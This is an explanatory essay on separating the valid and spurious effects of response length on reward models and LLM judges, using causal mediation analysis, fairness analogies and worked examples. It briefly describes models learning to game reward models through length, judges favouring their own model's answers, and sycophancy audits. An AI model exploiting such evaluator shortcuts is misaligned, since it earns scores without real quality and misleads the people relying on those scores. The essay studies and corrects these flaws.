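# Separating valid from spurious effects of response length in learned evaluators with mediation analysis

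## Learned evaluators, their preference for length, and the causal terms needed

A learned evaluator is a trained model that scores or compares the responses of language models. Developers use learned evaluators to rank models, train them and choose data when human raters would be too slow or too expensive. Many of these evaluators tend to score longer responses higher. This tendency may be partly deserved, since a longer answer has room for more correct and relevant information, but it may also be partly a shortcut, in which length raises the score whether or not the extra words add anything. Mediation analysis is a set of causal inference methods for working out how much of a cause's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable, which here is what the response conveys.

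### Reward models and LLM judges

A reward model takes in an instruction and a response and returns a single number. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that it is usually a pretrained language model with a linear layer on top that turns the model's internal state into a score. It is trained on pairs of responses to the same instruction, each labeled to show which response a human rater or another AI model preferred. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, gives a typical recipe. The developers added the linear layer to a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and made only one pass through the human preference pairs, because they found that longer training gave worse results.

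An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to evaluate responses. The prompt contains the instruction, one or more responses, and usually some criteria. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists four forms of output: a score, a yes-or-no answer, a choice between two responses, and a selection from several options. The judge may also write out its reasoning before the verdict.

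In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, Kargi and Salinas (2026) had judges grade two responses from 1 to 10 on adherence, helpfulness, factuality, completeness, clarity and fluency, then averaged the six differences between the responses' grades. They repeated this with the order of the responses reversed, because judges often favour the response that comes first. Because completeness is one of the criteria, a longer answer can earn marks under the judge's own instructions.

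### From pairwise preferences to a win rate

A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which the evaluator prefers its response to an opponent's, with a tie usually counting as half a win. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects win rates to scores. If two responses to the same instruction have scores S₁ and S₂, the model gives the probability that the first one wins as

P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(S₁ − S₂))).

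Equal scores give a probability of 50%. Training adjusts the reward model so that this formula assigns high probability to the raters' choices. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the rater's choice. It is about 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.05 when the preferred response is three points ahead, and 3.05 when it is three points behind.

The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding five points to every response's score would not change any prediction, which is why *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that the absolute value of a reward has no probabilistic meaning. Any statement about the effect of length on a reward must therefore be about a difference between two scores.

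Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference S₁ − S₂ equals the log-odds that the first response beats the second. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of a win. The Bradley-Terry formula above converts log-odds back to a win rate: log-odds of 0 correspond to 50%, 1 to 73%, and 2 to 88%. An LLM judge's marks out of ten are on an arbitrary scale, so Kargi and Salinas multiply the difference in marks by a fitted constant before they convert it.

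Leaderboards apply the same formula to whole models, giving each model a strength instead of giving each response a score. Many then report these strengths on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point gap means odds of about 10 to 1 that the higher-rated model wins (*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, 2026), or a win rate of about 91%.

The conversion from log-odds to win rate is not linear, so the same change in log-odds can have different effects on win rate. If extra length adds 0.5 to the log-odds, a model that was winning half its comparisons rises to 62%, while a model that was winning 90% rises only to about 94%. Converting the average log-odds also doesn't generally give the average win rate. If a model has log-odds of 3 on half the instructions and −1 on the other half, its win rate is 61%, but converting the average log-odds of 1 gives 73%.

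### Where the scores go

Kargi and Salinas describe LLM judges as the dominant way to build a leaderboard when human votes cost too much. A current example is the Elo ranking in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, for which a panel of judges compares models' outputs in pairs on 220 knowledge-work tasks. The choice of judge can change such rankings substantially. Kargi and Salinas point to a Gemini 2.5 model on Arena-Hard, which compares each model with a fixed opponent. The model's win rate was 79.0% under one judge and 49.1% under another, which moved it from second place to eighth.

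In training, reinforcement learning pushes up the score a model's responses get from the reward model, so the model can learn to write at whatever length scores well. The third use is filtering. *Penalizing Length* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies metrics that estimate the quality of a translation without a reference translation. Developers use these metrics to select training data and to pick the best of several candidate translations, and a preference for some length will affect both choices.

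### A measured preference for length

In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed recent measurement. They collected responses from five models to each of 243 instructions in seven languages and paired them to make 2,205 comparisons. For each pair, human annotators chose the better response or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Twelve LLM judges did the same, judging each pair in both orders.

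On average, the judges favored the longer response in 64.9% of comparisons and the human annotators in 60.2%. Ten of the twelve judges exceeded the human rate, GPT-4o-mini by the most (11.3 points), while Phi-4-mini was 2.0 points below it. For overall quality, the gap between the judges' rate and the annotators' was −0.2 points when the two lengths differed by less than a quarter and 9.1 points when one response was at least twice as long as the other. When the annotators saw a tie and a judge did not, the judge chose the longer response 68.7% of the time.

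The 4.7-point gap between judges and humans equals the size of the shortcut only if the human rate reflects exactly how much length should count. Human annotators may also favor length too much, in which case the gap understates the problem. Or the judges may give more credit for correct detail than the single annotator for each pair did, in which case the gap overstates it. The excess was only 1.4 points for relevance, where additional information ought to count most, and 6.2 points for safety, where annotators recorded ties in 94.6% of pairs and length has little obvious bearing. This looks more like a shortcut than a preference for content, but it does not establish how large the shortcut is, and Mikhailov and colleagues note that length and content vary together in their data.

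Newer judges show a similar pattern. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practicing physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written them. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. This is stronger evidence than a raw correlation because the analysis compared answers to the same question ranked by the same judge, and controlled for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared in the list. The analysis did not control for what the answers contained, and Ansari and colleagues leave open whether added detail, needless verbosity or both explain the result.

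Evaluators also differ in whether they prefer longer or shorter text. Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of translations that two professional annotators had judged equal in quality. Gemini-2.5-Flash, prompted as a judge, favored the longer one in 58 to 59% of cases. For translations into English, CometKiwi, a metric trained on human ratings, favored the shorter one in 60% of cases.

### Why a correlation cannot settle the matter

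Suppose one evaluator adds a point for every relevant fact in a response, and another adds a point for every fifty words. If every response contains one relevant fact per fifty words, the two evaluators will give identical scores, and those scores will have the same correlation with length, even though only the first evaluator is working as intended. Collecting more responses of this kind will not help tell them apart. Their scores differ only on responses where facts and words do not rise together, such as those with padding, meaning added words that carry no new relevant information.

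Length and score can be correlated even when length does not affect the evaluator's scores. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *RATE* with a classifier that distinguishes positive text from negative text. They drew a series of samples of film reviews, with longer reviews more likely to be positive in each successive sample. The gap between the average scores of long and short reviews widened across the samples, even though the classifier stayed the same. When they instead estimated the effect of length by rewriting reviews to a different length, the estimate was close to zero.

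Some papers on length bias overlook this difficulty. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) plotted reward against length for 4,000 model outputs, found a strong correlation, and concluded that it contradicted human intent, reasoning that length alone should not determine how helpful an output is. But a reward model that ignored length would produce the same plot if the longer outputs were better. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.37 between reward and length as length bias, in reward models that their developers had trained to have none. The training may have failed, or the longer responses in the test data may have deserved higher rewards.

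The data used to train reward models has the same ambiguity. Longer responses are over-represented among the preferred answers in preference datasets, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) identifies this as the reason a reward model can learn to use length as a proxy for quality. The counts alone do not show how often raters preferred the longer answers for their content.

In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) studied judges of answers to questions about images. They measured how much more accurate a judge was when the more informative answer was correct than when it was wrong. For GPT-4o the gap was 59.0 percentage points. More informative answers tend to be longer, so a preference for information can look like a preference for length. When Zou and colleagues kept only pairs of nearly equal length, the gap shrank to 44.6 points, so length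 accounts for at most a modest part of it. However, their definition of "informative" includes false detail, which does not deserve credit either.

### The causal vocabulary

The variable L is the length of a response, and C is its content, meaning the relevant and correct information it conveys. S is the evaluator's score, M is the model that wrote the response, and X is the instruction the response answers.

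A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable that it directly affects. For responses and scores, a reasonable first graph has these arrows:

- from X to L, C and S, because the instruction shapes the response and the evaluator reads both;
- from M to L, C and S;
- from L to C and S;
- from C to S.

The direct arrow from M to S needs justification, since judges usually do not know which model wrote an answer. Ansari and colleagues found that, with names hidden, judges ranked their own model's answer 1.22 places higher on average than other judges ranked the same answer. This suggests that something in the writing besides length and content, perhaps its style, affects the score.

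A confounder is a common cause of the supposed cause and the outcome. M is a confounder of L and S. If a more capable model writes longer and more accurate answers, length and score will rise together across models even where adding words to any one answer would not change its score. X is another confounder, because some instructions call for an essay and others for a single word. An analyst estimating the effect of length has to adjust for both, as Ansari and colleagues did.

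A mediator lies on a path between cause and outcome. Content (C) is a mediator because a longer response can hold more content, which can earn a higher score. Unlike adjusting for a confounder, adjusting for a mediator removes part of the real effect of length (L). The effect of adjusting for C therefore depends on the assumed direction of the arrow between L and C. If we assume that a writer first decides what to say and the length follows, the arrow runs from C to L, and content is a confounder.

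A collider is a variable that two others both affect. S is a collider of L and C, so filtering responses by score can distort the relationship between them. Suppose length and content are unrelated and the evaluator rewards both. Among the responses that pass the filter, short ones will tend to have more content than long ones, because a short response needs more content to score high enough. The filter therefore creates a negative correlation between length and content.

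An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer affect it. Rewriting a 150-word response to 300 words and scoring both versions is an intervention on L. Looking up responses that were already 300 words long is an observation, and M and X will have influenced which responses those are.

A potential outcome is the value that the outcome would take under a given intervention. For the 150-word response, S(150) is the score it received and S(300) is the score it would have received at 300 words. We can't observe S(300), because the response exists at only one length. Reber and colleagues define the effect of an attribute as the average difference between two such potential outcomes, with everything else about the response unchanged. This condition is ambiguous for length, because the 300-word version might carry the same content as the original or whatever content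 the writer would have put into 300 words. Those are different responses with different scores, and the distinction between direct and indirect effects depends on which one is meant.

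## Deciding which routes from length to score are valid

Extra words make room for more content. Whether the effect of length includes that content depends on how length and content are related, and two rival causal graphs describe that relationship. Both graphs omit the model M and the instruction X, which are treated as fixed.

### Graph A and Graph B

- Graph A: L → C → S, plus L → S. Length makes room for content.
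- Graph B: C → L → S, plus C → S. Content requires words.

In Graph A, length affects content. An editor who gives a reporter 800 words instead of 300 will get more interviews and more background, because the reporter has space to fill. Graph B shows content determining length, as when directions with twelve turns take more words than directions with three. The person giving directions doesn't choose the word count first.

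The arrow from L to S is the shortcut in both graphs, but the graphs differ in what else length affects. Suppose an evaluator gives 2 points for each relevant fact and 1 point for every 100 words, and every response contains one relevant fact per 100 words. A response that is 100 words longer will then score 3 points higher, whichever graph is right. Under Graph A, asking the writer for 100 more words would raise the score by 3 points, of which 2 are deserved. Under Graph B, lengthening a response adds no facts, so the score would rise by 1 undeserved point.

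*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery and undue agreement in Google's Gemini models, gives an example of Graph B. Across 1,200 responses, judges tended to give longer replies higher sycophancy scores (rank correlation 0.18). The paper suggests that judges may reward length, or that longer replies may contain more flattery, "since praise takes words". In one category, where the most flattering replies were short and effusive, the correlation was −0.16. This rules out a judge that responds to length alone, but not one that responds to both flattery and length.

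An experiment with lawyers looks more like Graph A. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents at three levels of quality and asked practicing attorneys to choose between them. The better document was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons. The researchers then regenerated the weaker documents with a higher word target, which made them longer than the better ones by about the same margin. The attorneys' preference for the better document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If the change only reversed the effect of length, length accounts for about two-thirds of the better documents' original advantage over 50%. But the higher word target may also have led the model to write more useful analysis, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the result cannot separate a bias toward length from a difference in substance.

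Both graphs can apply to the same response. A model trained to write long answers will add content to fill them, and a question with six parts needs a longer answer to be adequate. A causal graph of this kind cannot contain a loop, so an analyst who thinks length and content affect each other must either choose the dominant direction or use separate variables for earlier and later parts of the text.

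### The reader's time

Longer responses also take more time to read. Someone who reads 250 words a minute wastes a minute on 250 words of padding. An evaluator can reasonably count that wasted time against a response, which adds a third route from length to score, with a negative effect.

In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around this burden, using 304 prompts for which a short answer is enough, such as a request for a capital city or a one-line command. For each prompt, they wrote the shortest answer that was still correct, clear and sufficient, then counted how many characters longer a model's answer was. They also list energy use and fees as burdens of excess length. These may fall on someone other than the reader, so a designer has to decide whose burdens the score should reflect.

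If reading time matters, padding should lower the score. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that Claude and GPT-4o already penalize filler while rewarding real completeness. Requiring length to have no direct effect assumes that the reader's time doesn't matter, which is a value judgement and may be wrong. A direct effect of zero can also hide a shortcut. If a judge adds half a point because a long answer looks thorough and subtracts half a point because it wastes time, the two effects cancel out.

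### Path-specific fairness and the Berkeley case

Researchers who study discrimination face a similar problem, with sex or race in place of length. Path-specific fairness definitions allow a protected attribute to affect a decision along some causal paths but not others.

The standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in fall 1973. The university admitted about 44.2% of 8,442 male applicants and 34.6% of 4,321 female applicants (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*). Within departments, however, the rates for men and women did not differ significantly. Women had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into.

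A simplified case with two departments shows how this can happen. One department admits 60% of its applicants and the other admits 20%, regardless of sex. If 80% of men and 30% of women apply to the first department, the university admits 52% of men and 32% of women. The whole gap passes through the choice of department rather than the direct path from sex to admission.

People can accept this calculation and the graph behind it and still disagree about whether the gap is fair. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) calls the effect through department choice "not unfair". But the original 1975 study, quoted in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018), said that women were "shunted by their socialisation and education" toward crowded and poorly funded fields. Loftus and colleagues describe accepting the department route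 as a "judgement call", because it assumes that applicants chose freely.

The statistician William Kruskal objected that comparing applicants within departments is misleading if some unrecorded factor affects both the choice of department and the admission decision. Better data could resolve this objection, but would not show which routes a university ought to accept.

Once someone has made that choice, the mathematics is straightforward. Chiappa and Gillam define a decision as fair to a person if it would have been the same had their sex been different along the unfair paths only. In a linear model, the effect along a path is the product of the coefficients on its arrows. They add up these products for the unfair paths and subtract the total from the prediction, which keeps the other information about the person. A path through an acceptable variable is still unfair if it reaches that variable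 through an unacceptable one.

The same correction works for the evaluator that gives 2 points per fact and 1 point per 100 words. A 350-word response with four facts scores 11.5. If the designer considers the direct path from length to score a shortcut and chooses 150 words as the baseline, the correction removes 2 points and leaves 9.5. If the instruction asked for about 350 words, the designer might accept the direct path and leave the score at 11.5, even though the evaluator behaves the same way in both cases.

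Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, criticize definitions of this kind for what happens when institutions follow them. They proved that when an admissions policy must satisfy a causal definition of fairness, including a path-specific one, there is almost always an unconstrained policy that would produce both more graduates and a more diverse class. Everyone who values both outcomes would prefer the unconstrained policy. The theorem concerns admissions with limited places and does not apply directly to scoring text. Still, blocking a route that someone has labeled illegitimate may produce a worse evaluator, so the designer has to check the result against the evaluator's purpose.

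Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to separating the paths at all. They argue that patterns such as men going into mathematics are part of what sex means as a social category, so sex and department choice are not separate causes that could change independently. This objection is weaker for length, since a writer can add padding without changing the content. It still has some force when the content changes, because adding a fact usually makes a response longer.

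### Three standards for what counts as valid

The designer can declare which features are spurious. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and overlap with the question's wording as spurious. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) treats length as spurious in mathematical reasoning, where the choice is easier to defend because lengthening a wrong solution does not make it right.

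A declaration is clear and easy to make, but an experiment that assumes it cannot also test it. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates human preferences that depend only on content, so the effect of length is zero "by construction". The proposed correction gives length a weight close to zero, as it should. This shows that the correction works when the declaration is true, but not that real readers are indifferent to length.

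Another standard counts an evaluator's preference for longer responses as spurious only to the extent that it exceeds the human preference. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 usually agreed with human annotators when they had chosen the longer response, but much less often when they had chosen the shorter one. Borrowing from fairness research, they proposed that an unbiased judge should be equally accurate in both cases. By their measure, the bias was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5. They set aside whether the longer responses were actually more helpful, because they wanted to replace human annotators with a model that made the same choices.

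With numerical scores, an analyst can subtract the human score from the judge's score and regress the difference on length. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) demonstrates this on simulated data with a built-in length bias. The judges' average score correlated at 0.88 with the human average, which would normally count as good agreement. Yet for each standard deviation of extra length, the judges' scores rose by 0.23 points relative to the humans' on a scale from 0 to 5.

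This standard's weakness is that humans may also reward length for bad reasons. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of multilingual evaluation, found that human annotators favored longer answers slightly more than LLM judges did, so by the human standard those judges were giving length too little weight.

The remaining standard holds correctness fixed. If two answers are both correct, a preference for the longer one counts as spurious, and so does a preference for a long wrong answer over a short correct one. Borisov and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Chiang and Lee in which GPT-4 judges systematically preferred long wrong answers to short correct ones. This standard does not depend on annotators' tastes, but it needs questions whose answers someone can check. That is difficult in legal work, where, as Yang and colleagues point out, a strong brief can lose because the facts were against it.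 Correctness is also not the only thing worth rewarding. A command that deletes files is better with a warning, even though the command is correct without one.

The three standards can lead to different conclusions about the same pair of answers. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia. One model answers "Canberra", and another adds two accurate sentences about why it is not Sydney. An evaluator scores the longer answer 0.5 points higher, and human raters would score it 0.3 points higher. All 0.5 points are spurious under the standard that holds correctness fixed, because both answers are correct. Only the 0.2 points beyond the human difference are spurious under the human standard. A designer who wants answers to include background may decide that none of the 0.5 points are spurious.

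### When the valid influence of length varies by question

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that no single rule about length suits every question. A user who asks for something to be explained as if to a five-year-old may want a long answer, while one who asks what makes garlic spicy may want a sentence. They therefore built a reward model in which the influence of length depends on the question:

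reward = quality score + (weight for this question × length score).

One shared language model feeds three small output layers, which produce the quality score, the length score and the weight. Training pushes the quality score to be uncorrelated with the number of tokens in the response and the length score to be highly correlated with it. It also pushes the quality and length layers to rely on different features. The weight layer takes only the question as input and is trained on human preferences.

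Bu and colleagues trained this model on WebGPT, a set of 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. They compared it with an ordinary reward model and two existing corrections. One correction balances the training pairs by length. The other, Odin, also learns separate quality and length scores but then discards the length score.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation of reward with length | Errors where humans chose the shorter answer | Errors where humans chose the longer answer |
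|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| Odin | 57.9% | −0.07 | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | −0.02 | 46.6% | 30.5% |

The two existing corrections removed the correlation with length but more than doubled the errors on pairs where humans had preferred the longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites this result as a sign that suppressing length uniformly can remove informative content. The adaptive model also removed the correlation, but it made fewer of these errors than the two corrections and was slightly more accurate than the ordinary model.

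The last two columns are weaker evidence than they appear. Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs into "length-neutral" and "length-sensitive" data by which answer humans had chosen, not by what the question required, so any model that favors shorter answers will do better in one column and worse in the other. A more direct test used questions from forums on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. The correlation between human ratings and length varied by forum, and the adaptive model's reliance on length followed that variation more closely than the other models' did. But longer answers may have been rated higher in some forums because they contained more information there.

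In four further tests, the adaptive model was more accurate than both existing corrections, but it beat the ordinary reward model in only one, a set of multi-turn conversations (65.1% against 63.4%). It was less accurate than the ordinary model on technical questions and with two other base models. When the researchers used the reward models to train chatbots, the one trained with the adaptive model gave shorter responses, averaging 228 against 261. GPT-4o preferred its responses in 37% of comparisons and those of the chatbot trained with the ordinary model in 28%, with the rest tied. If GPT-4o favors longer answers, as many judges do, this result understates the improvement.

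Another weakness of the design is that its length score cannot reliably distinguish detail from padding, because training ties that score to the number of tokens. On a question where the model has learned to give length a large positive weight, padding may earn the same bonus as a fuller explanation.

### Formatting, citations and stated confidence

Other features of a response can affect its score through both valid routes and shortcuts. A numbered list can make steps easier to follow, or it can merely look organized. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time and compared evaluators' choices with the majority view of three human annotators. The models preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time. Yet reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs, compared with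 more than half of the pairs for vagueness and for jargon. By the human standard, most of the preference for structure is valid, though people may also reward a tidy appearance.

A citation is valuable if it lets the reader check a claim and the source supports that claim. An evaluator that never opens the source may give the same credit to an invented reference. A requirement to cite can lead a writer to look for evidence, as in Graph A, and a writer who already has evidence will have more to cite, as in Graph B.

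Stated confidence is harder to separate from content, because it is a claim about how likely the answer is to be right. Changing "probably" to "certainly" adds no fact about the subject, but it misleads the reader if the answer has a 60% chance of being correct. An evaluator should therefore reward stated confidence when it matches the evidence and penalize it when it does not. An evaluator takes the shortcut when it rewards an answer for sounding sure regardless of the evidence.

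## Splitting the effect of length into routes

A designer may accept Graph A, in which length makes room for content, and want an evaluator to reward the content but not the length itself. The designer then needs to know how much of the effect of length goes through content and how much is direct. Length and content rise together in ordinary responses, so the definitions below rely on responses in which only one of them changes.

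### Setting length and content separately

Let C(l) be the content a response would have at length l, and S(l, c) the score it would get with length l and content c. Then S(l, C(l′)) is the score it would get with length l but the content it would have had at length l′.

S(300, C(300)) is the score of the 300-word response. S(300, C(150)) is the score of a 300-word response that conveys no more than the 150-word version, and S(150, C(300)) is the score of a 150-word response that conveys everything in the 300-word version.

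In the formulas below, L is the response's length above some baseline, measured in hundreds of tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process). L = 0 is the baseline response, and L = 1 is a response 100 tokens longer. Each formula gives the effect for one response, and analysts usually average these effects over many responses.

### The effects and their formulas

The total effect is the change in score when a writer makes a response longer and the content changes accordingly:

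TE = S(1, C(1)) − S(0, C(0)).

Both versions are ordinary responses. The total effect doesn't distinguish an evaluator that rewards facts from one that rewards words.

The controlled direct effect is the change in score when the response gets longer but the content stays at a value c that the analyst has chosen:

CDE(c) = S(1, c) − S(0, c).

The controlled direct effect is defined by holding the amount each response conveys at the same value, c, whatever its writer would have said. For example, an analyst might require every response to make three relevant points, first at the baseline length and then with 100 more tokens. Each value of c has its own controlled direct effect.

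The natural direct effect lets each response keep its own baseline content:

NDE = S(1, C(0)) − S(0, C(0)).

Padding a response with 100 tokens makes it longer without changing the number of points it makes, whether that number is two or ten.

For the natural indirect effect, the length stays at the baseline and the content rises to what the writer would have provided with 100 more tokens:

NIE = S(0, C(1)) − S(0, C(0)).

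*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) explains the difference between controlled and natural direct effects with the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may change how well the drug works. The controlled direct effect of the drug is its effect when everyone takes a prescribed dose of aspirin. The natural direct effect is its effect when each patient takes as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug.

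The natural and controlled direct effects can differ even for one person. For example, a patient might take aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug might work only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is then zero, because the patient would take no aspirin without the drug, but the controlled direct effect at one aspirin a day is not zero. Similarly, an evaluator might reward length only in responses that give evidence, while the writer gives evidence only in longer responses. Padding would then raise the score of a response that already had evidence, but not the score of a short response without it.

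Holding content fixed blocks the route through content, but the direct arrow from L to S has no variable on it to hold fixed, so there is no controlled indirect effect. Pearl's natural indirect effect avoids this problem by keeping length fixed and changing the content to what it would have been if the length had changed.

A path-specific effect extends this idea to any set of paths. Length takes its new value along the chosen paths and its baseline value along the others. Graph A has only two paths, so the effect along L → S is the natural direct effect and the effect along L → C → S is the natural indirect effect.

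More routes appear once the graph includes another mediator. Suppose longer responses also have more headings, and call the formatting F. The score is then S(l, C(l′), F(l″)), with a separate length for each route. The effect through formatting alone is

S(0, C(0), F(1)) − S(0, C(0), F(0)),

which is the gain from giving the baseline response the headings of the longer one. A designer who considers both content and headings valid would instead calculate S(0, C(1), F(1)) − S(0, C(0), F(0)).

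Mediators can also affect each other. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018) gives the example of a workshop meant to reduce depression among unemployed people. The workshop might raise participants' confidence, which could improve their mood directly or by helping them find a job. Similarly, extra content in a response might lead the writer to add headings, creating a route through content and then formatting. Separating that route from the one through content alone would require the content to take two values at once. Following earlier work, Le, Tu and colleagues (2026) call such a mediator a recanting witness in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*.

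### A worked example

Suppose that Graph A holds and that

C = 0.5L

S = 0.6C + 0.2L.

C is how much more content the response has than the baseline response, on some continuous scale. S is the log-odds that the response beats a fixed opponent. The baseline response has an even chance of winning, so its score is 0.

Adding 100 tokens to a response raises its content by 0.5 units, which adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 to the score. The tokens themselves add another 0.20, for a total effect of 0.50. The 0.30 is the natural indirect effect, which is valid, and the 0.20 is the natural direct effect, which is a shortcut. The controlled direct effect is also 0.20, whatever level the analyst holds content at.

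Researchers have traditionally calculated such effects by multiplying the regression coefficients along each path (0.5 × 0.6 for the route through content). Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2019), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*, warn that this gives a causal effect only under strong conditions, one of which is that the mediator's effect on the outcome does not depend on the cause. The definitions in terms of S(l, C(l′)) do not need that condition because they do not refer to a regression model.

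Average effects can hide differences between individual cases. Nguyen and colleagues invented data on eight students in a college preparation program, with self-awareness as the mediator. The direct effect on college readiness, measured on a ten-point scale, averages 0.5 points but ranges from −2 to 3 for individual students. Similarly, an evaluator could reward padding in some kinds of response and penalize it in others, while the average natural direct effect stayed close to zero.

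### When length and content interact

Now suppose that content counts for more in a longer response:

S = 0.6C + 0.2L + 0.1·C·L.

A unit of content is worth 0.6 at the baseline length and 0.7 in a response 100 tokens longer. Content still follows C = 0.5L. The four possible scores are:

| | Baseline content, C(0) | Content of the longer response, C(1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline length** | 0 | 0.30 |
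| **100 tokens longer** | 0.20 | 0.55 |

The total effect is now 0.55, and there are two ways to get from 0 to 0.55 in this table.

- **Padding first:** padding the baseline response adds 0.20, and replacing the padding with content then adds 0.35.
- **Content first:** adding the content without the length adds 0.30, and adding the length then adds 0.25.

Both splits are correct. They give different values for the shortcut because the extra 100 tokens raise the score by 0.20 when the response has the baseline content and by 0.25 when it has the additional content. The 0.05 difference arises only when both length and content change, so each split counts it as part of whichever change comes last.

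The natural direct and indirect effects both start from the baseline response. They are 0.20 and 0.30, which add up to 0.50, but the total effect is 0.55. Pearl proved that the total effect equals the direct effect of lengthening minus the indirect effect of shortening. Here the indirect effect of shortening is −0.35, the change in score from reducing the longer response's content to the baseline while keeping its length, and 0.20 − (−0.35) = 0.55. In a linear model without an interaction, reversing a change only reverses the sign of its effect, so the two natural effects add up to the total effect.

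These quantities have several names. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2021) uses "pure" for an effect that excludes the interaction and "total" for one that includes it. In these terms, the pure direct effect is 0.20 and the total direct effect is 0.25, while the pure indirect effect is 0.30 and the total indirect effect is 0.35. Other authors call all four "natural", so "the natural direct effect" in a paper could mean either 0.20 or 0.25.

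The interaction is small here, but in other cases it can account for the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* gives an example from Pearl and Mackenzie of a drug that activates a protein in the body and then attacks the disease together with it. Neither the drug nor the activated protein works against the disease alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero for an untreated patient, even though the treatment as a whole works.

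An evaluator might give one point to responses that are both long and rich in content, and nothing to any others. The split between routes would then depend entirely on whether padding or content is added first. If padding is added first, the score rises only when the content is added, so the whole point counts as a reward for content. With the opposite order, the whole point counts as a shortcut.

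A more detailed breakdown, described in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, has four parts and starts from a controlled direct effect. Suppose an analyst has tested padding only on responses with one full unit of extra content. The controlled direct effect at that level is 0.30. The parts are then:

- 0.30 for the controlled direct effect;
- −0.10 because padding is worth 0.20 at the baseline content, not 0.30;
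- 0.05 for the interaction that arises when content rises from C(0) to C(1);
- 0.30 for the content alone.

They add up to 0.55, and the first two add up to the natural direct effect of 0.20. Testing padding only on responses with unusually rich content would therefore have overstated its benefit to an ordinary response by 50%.

### What to report

Nguyen and colleagues see the existence of two splits as a sign of a hidden assumption in the question rather than a defect. The question assumes that the total effect consists of two separate parts that do not interact. When a researcher takes the effect of one route for granted and wants to know whether the other also has an effect, they recommend changing the first of these routes first. For example, a researcher who assumes a direct effect and wants to know whether there is also an indirect one should start by changing the direct route. If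 the aim is only to describe the effect, they recommend reporting both splits.

Most designers of evaluators already expect content to raise the score and want to know whether length adds anything more. By this reasoning, they should put content first, which gives a shortcut of 0.25. However, Nguyen and colleagues found that papers on mediation methods present either both splits or only the one that starts with the direct effect. A designer who used that more common split would report 0.20.

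The padding-first figure, 0.20, is still useful if the concern is that someone will pad short responses to get a better score, because it is how much padding would raise the score.

Designers who want to remove the shortcut face a related choice of which length the evaluator should treat every response as having. In Pearl's hiring example, if employers could not learn an applicant's sex, any remaining difference in how often they hired men and women would come through qualifications. Similarly, an evaluator that treated every response as having the baseline length would still prefer the longer response by 0.30 because of its content. If it treated every response as 100 tokens longer than the baseline, the preference would be 0.35. Both versions ignore the actual length but give different results, so a corrected score is incomplete without its reference length.

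The effects also depend on which lengths are compared. In the same example, the next 100 tokens (from L = 1 to L = 2) add 0.65 instead of 0.55. The shortcut is 0.25 with padding first and 0.30 with content first.

The most useful report would therefore give all four scores and the two lengths, so that readers could calculate either split. If there is room for only one line, "0.30 for content, 0.20 for length and 0.05 for the two together" is better than a single figure for the shortcut.

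Whether the 0.05 is valid depends on why the interaction exists. Longer explanations may make each point easier to understand, which would justify giving the content more credit. Or the evaluator may score the same points higher in a long response even when they are no clearer. The arithmetic is identical in both cases, so the designer needs other evidence to decide.

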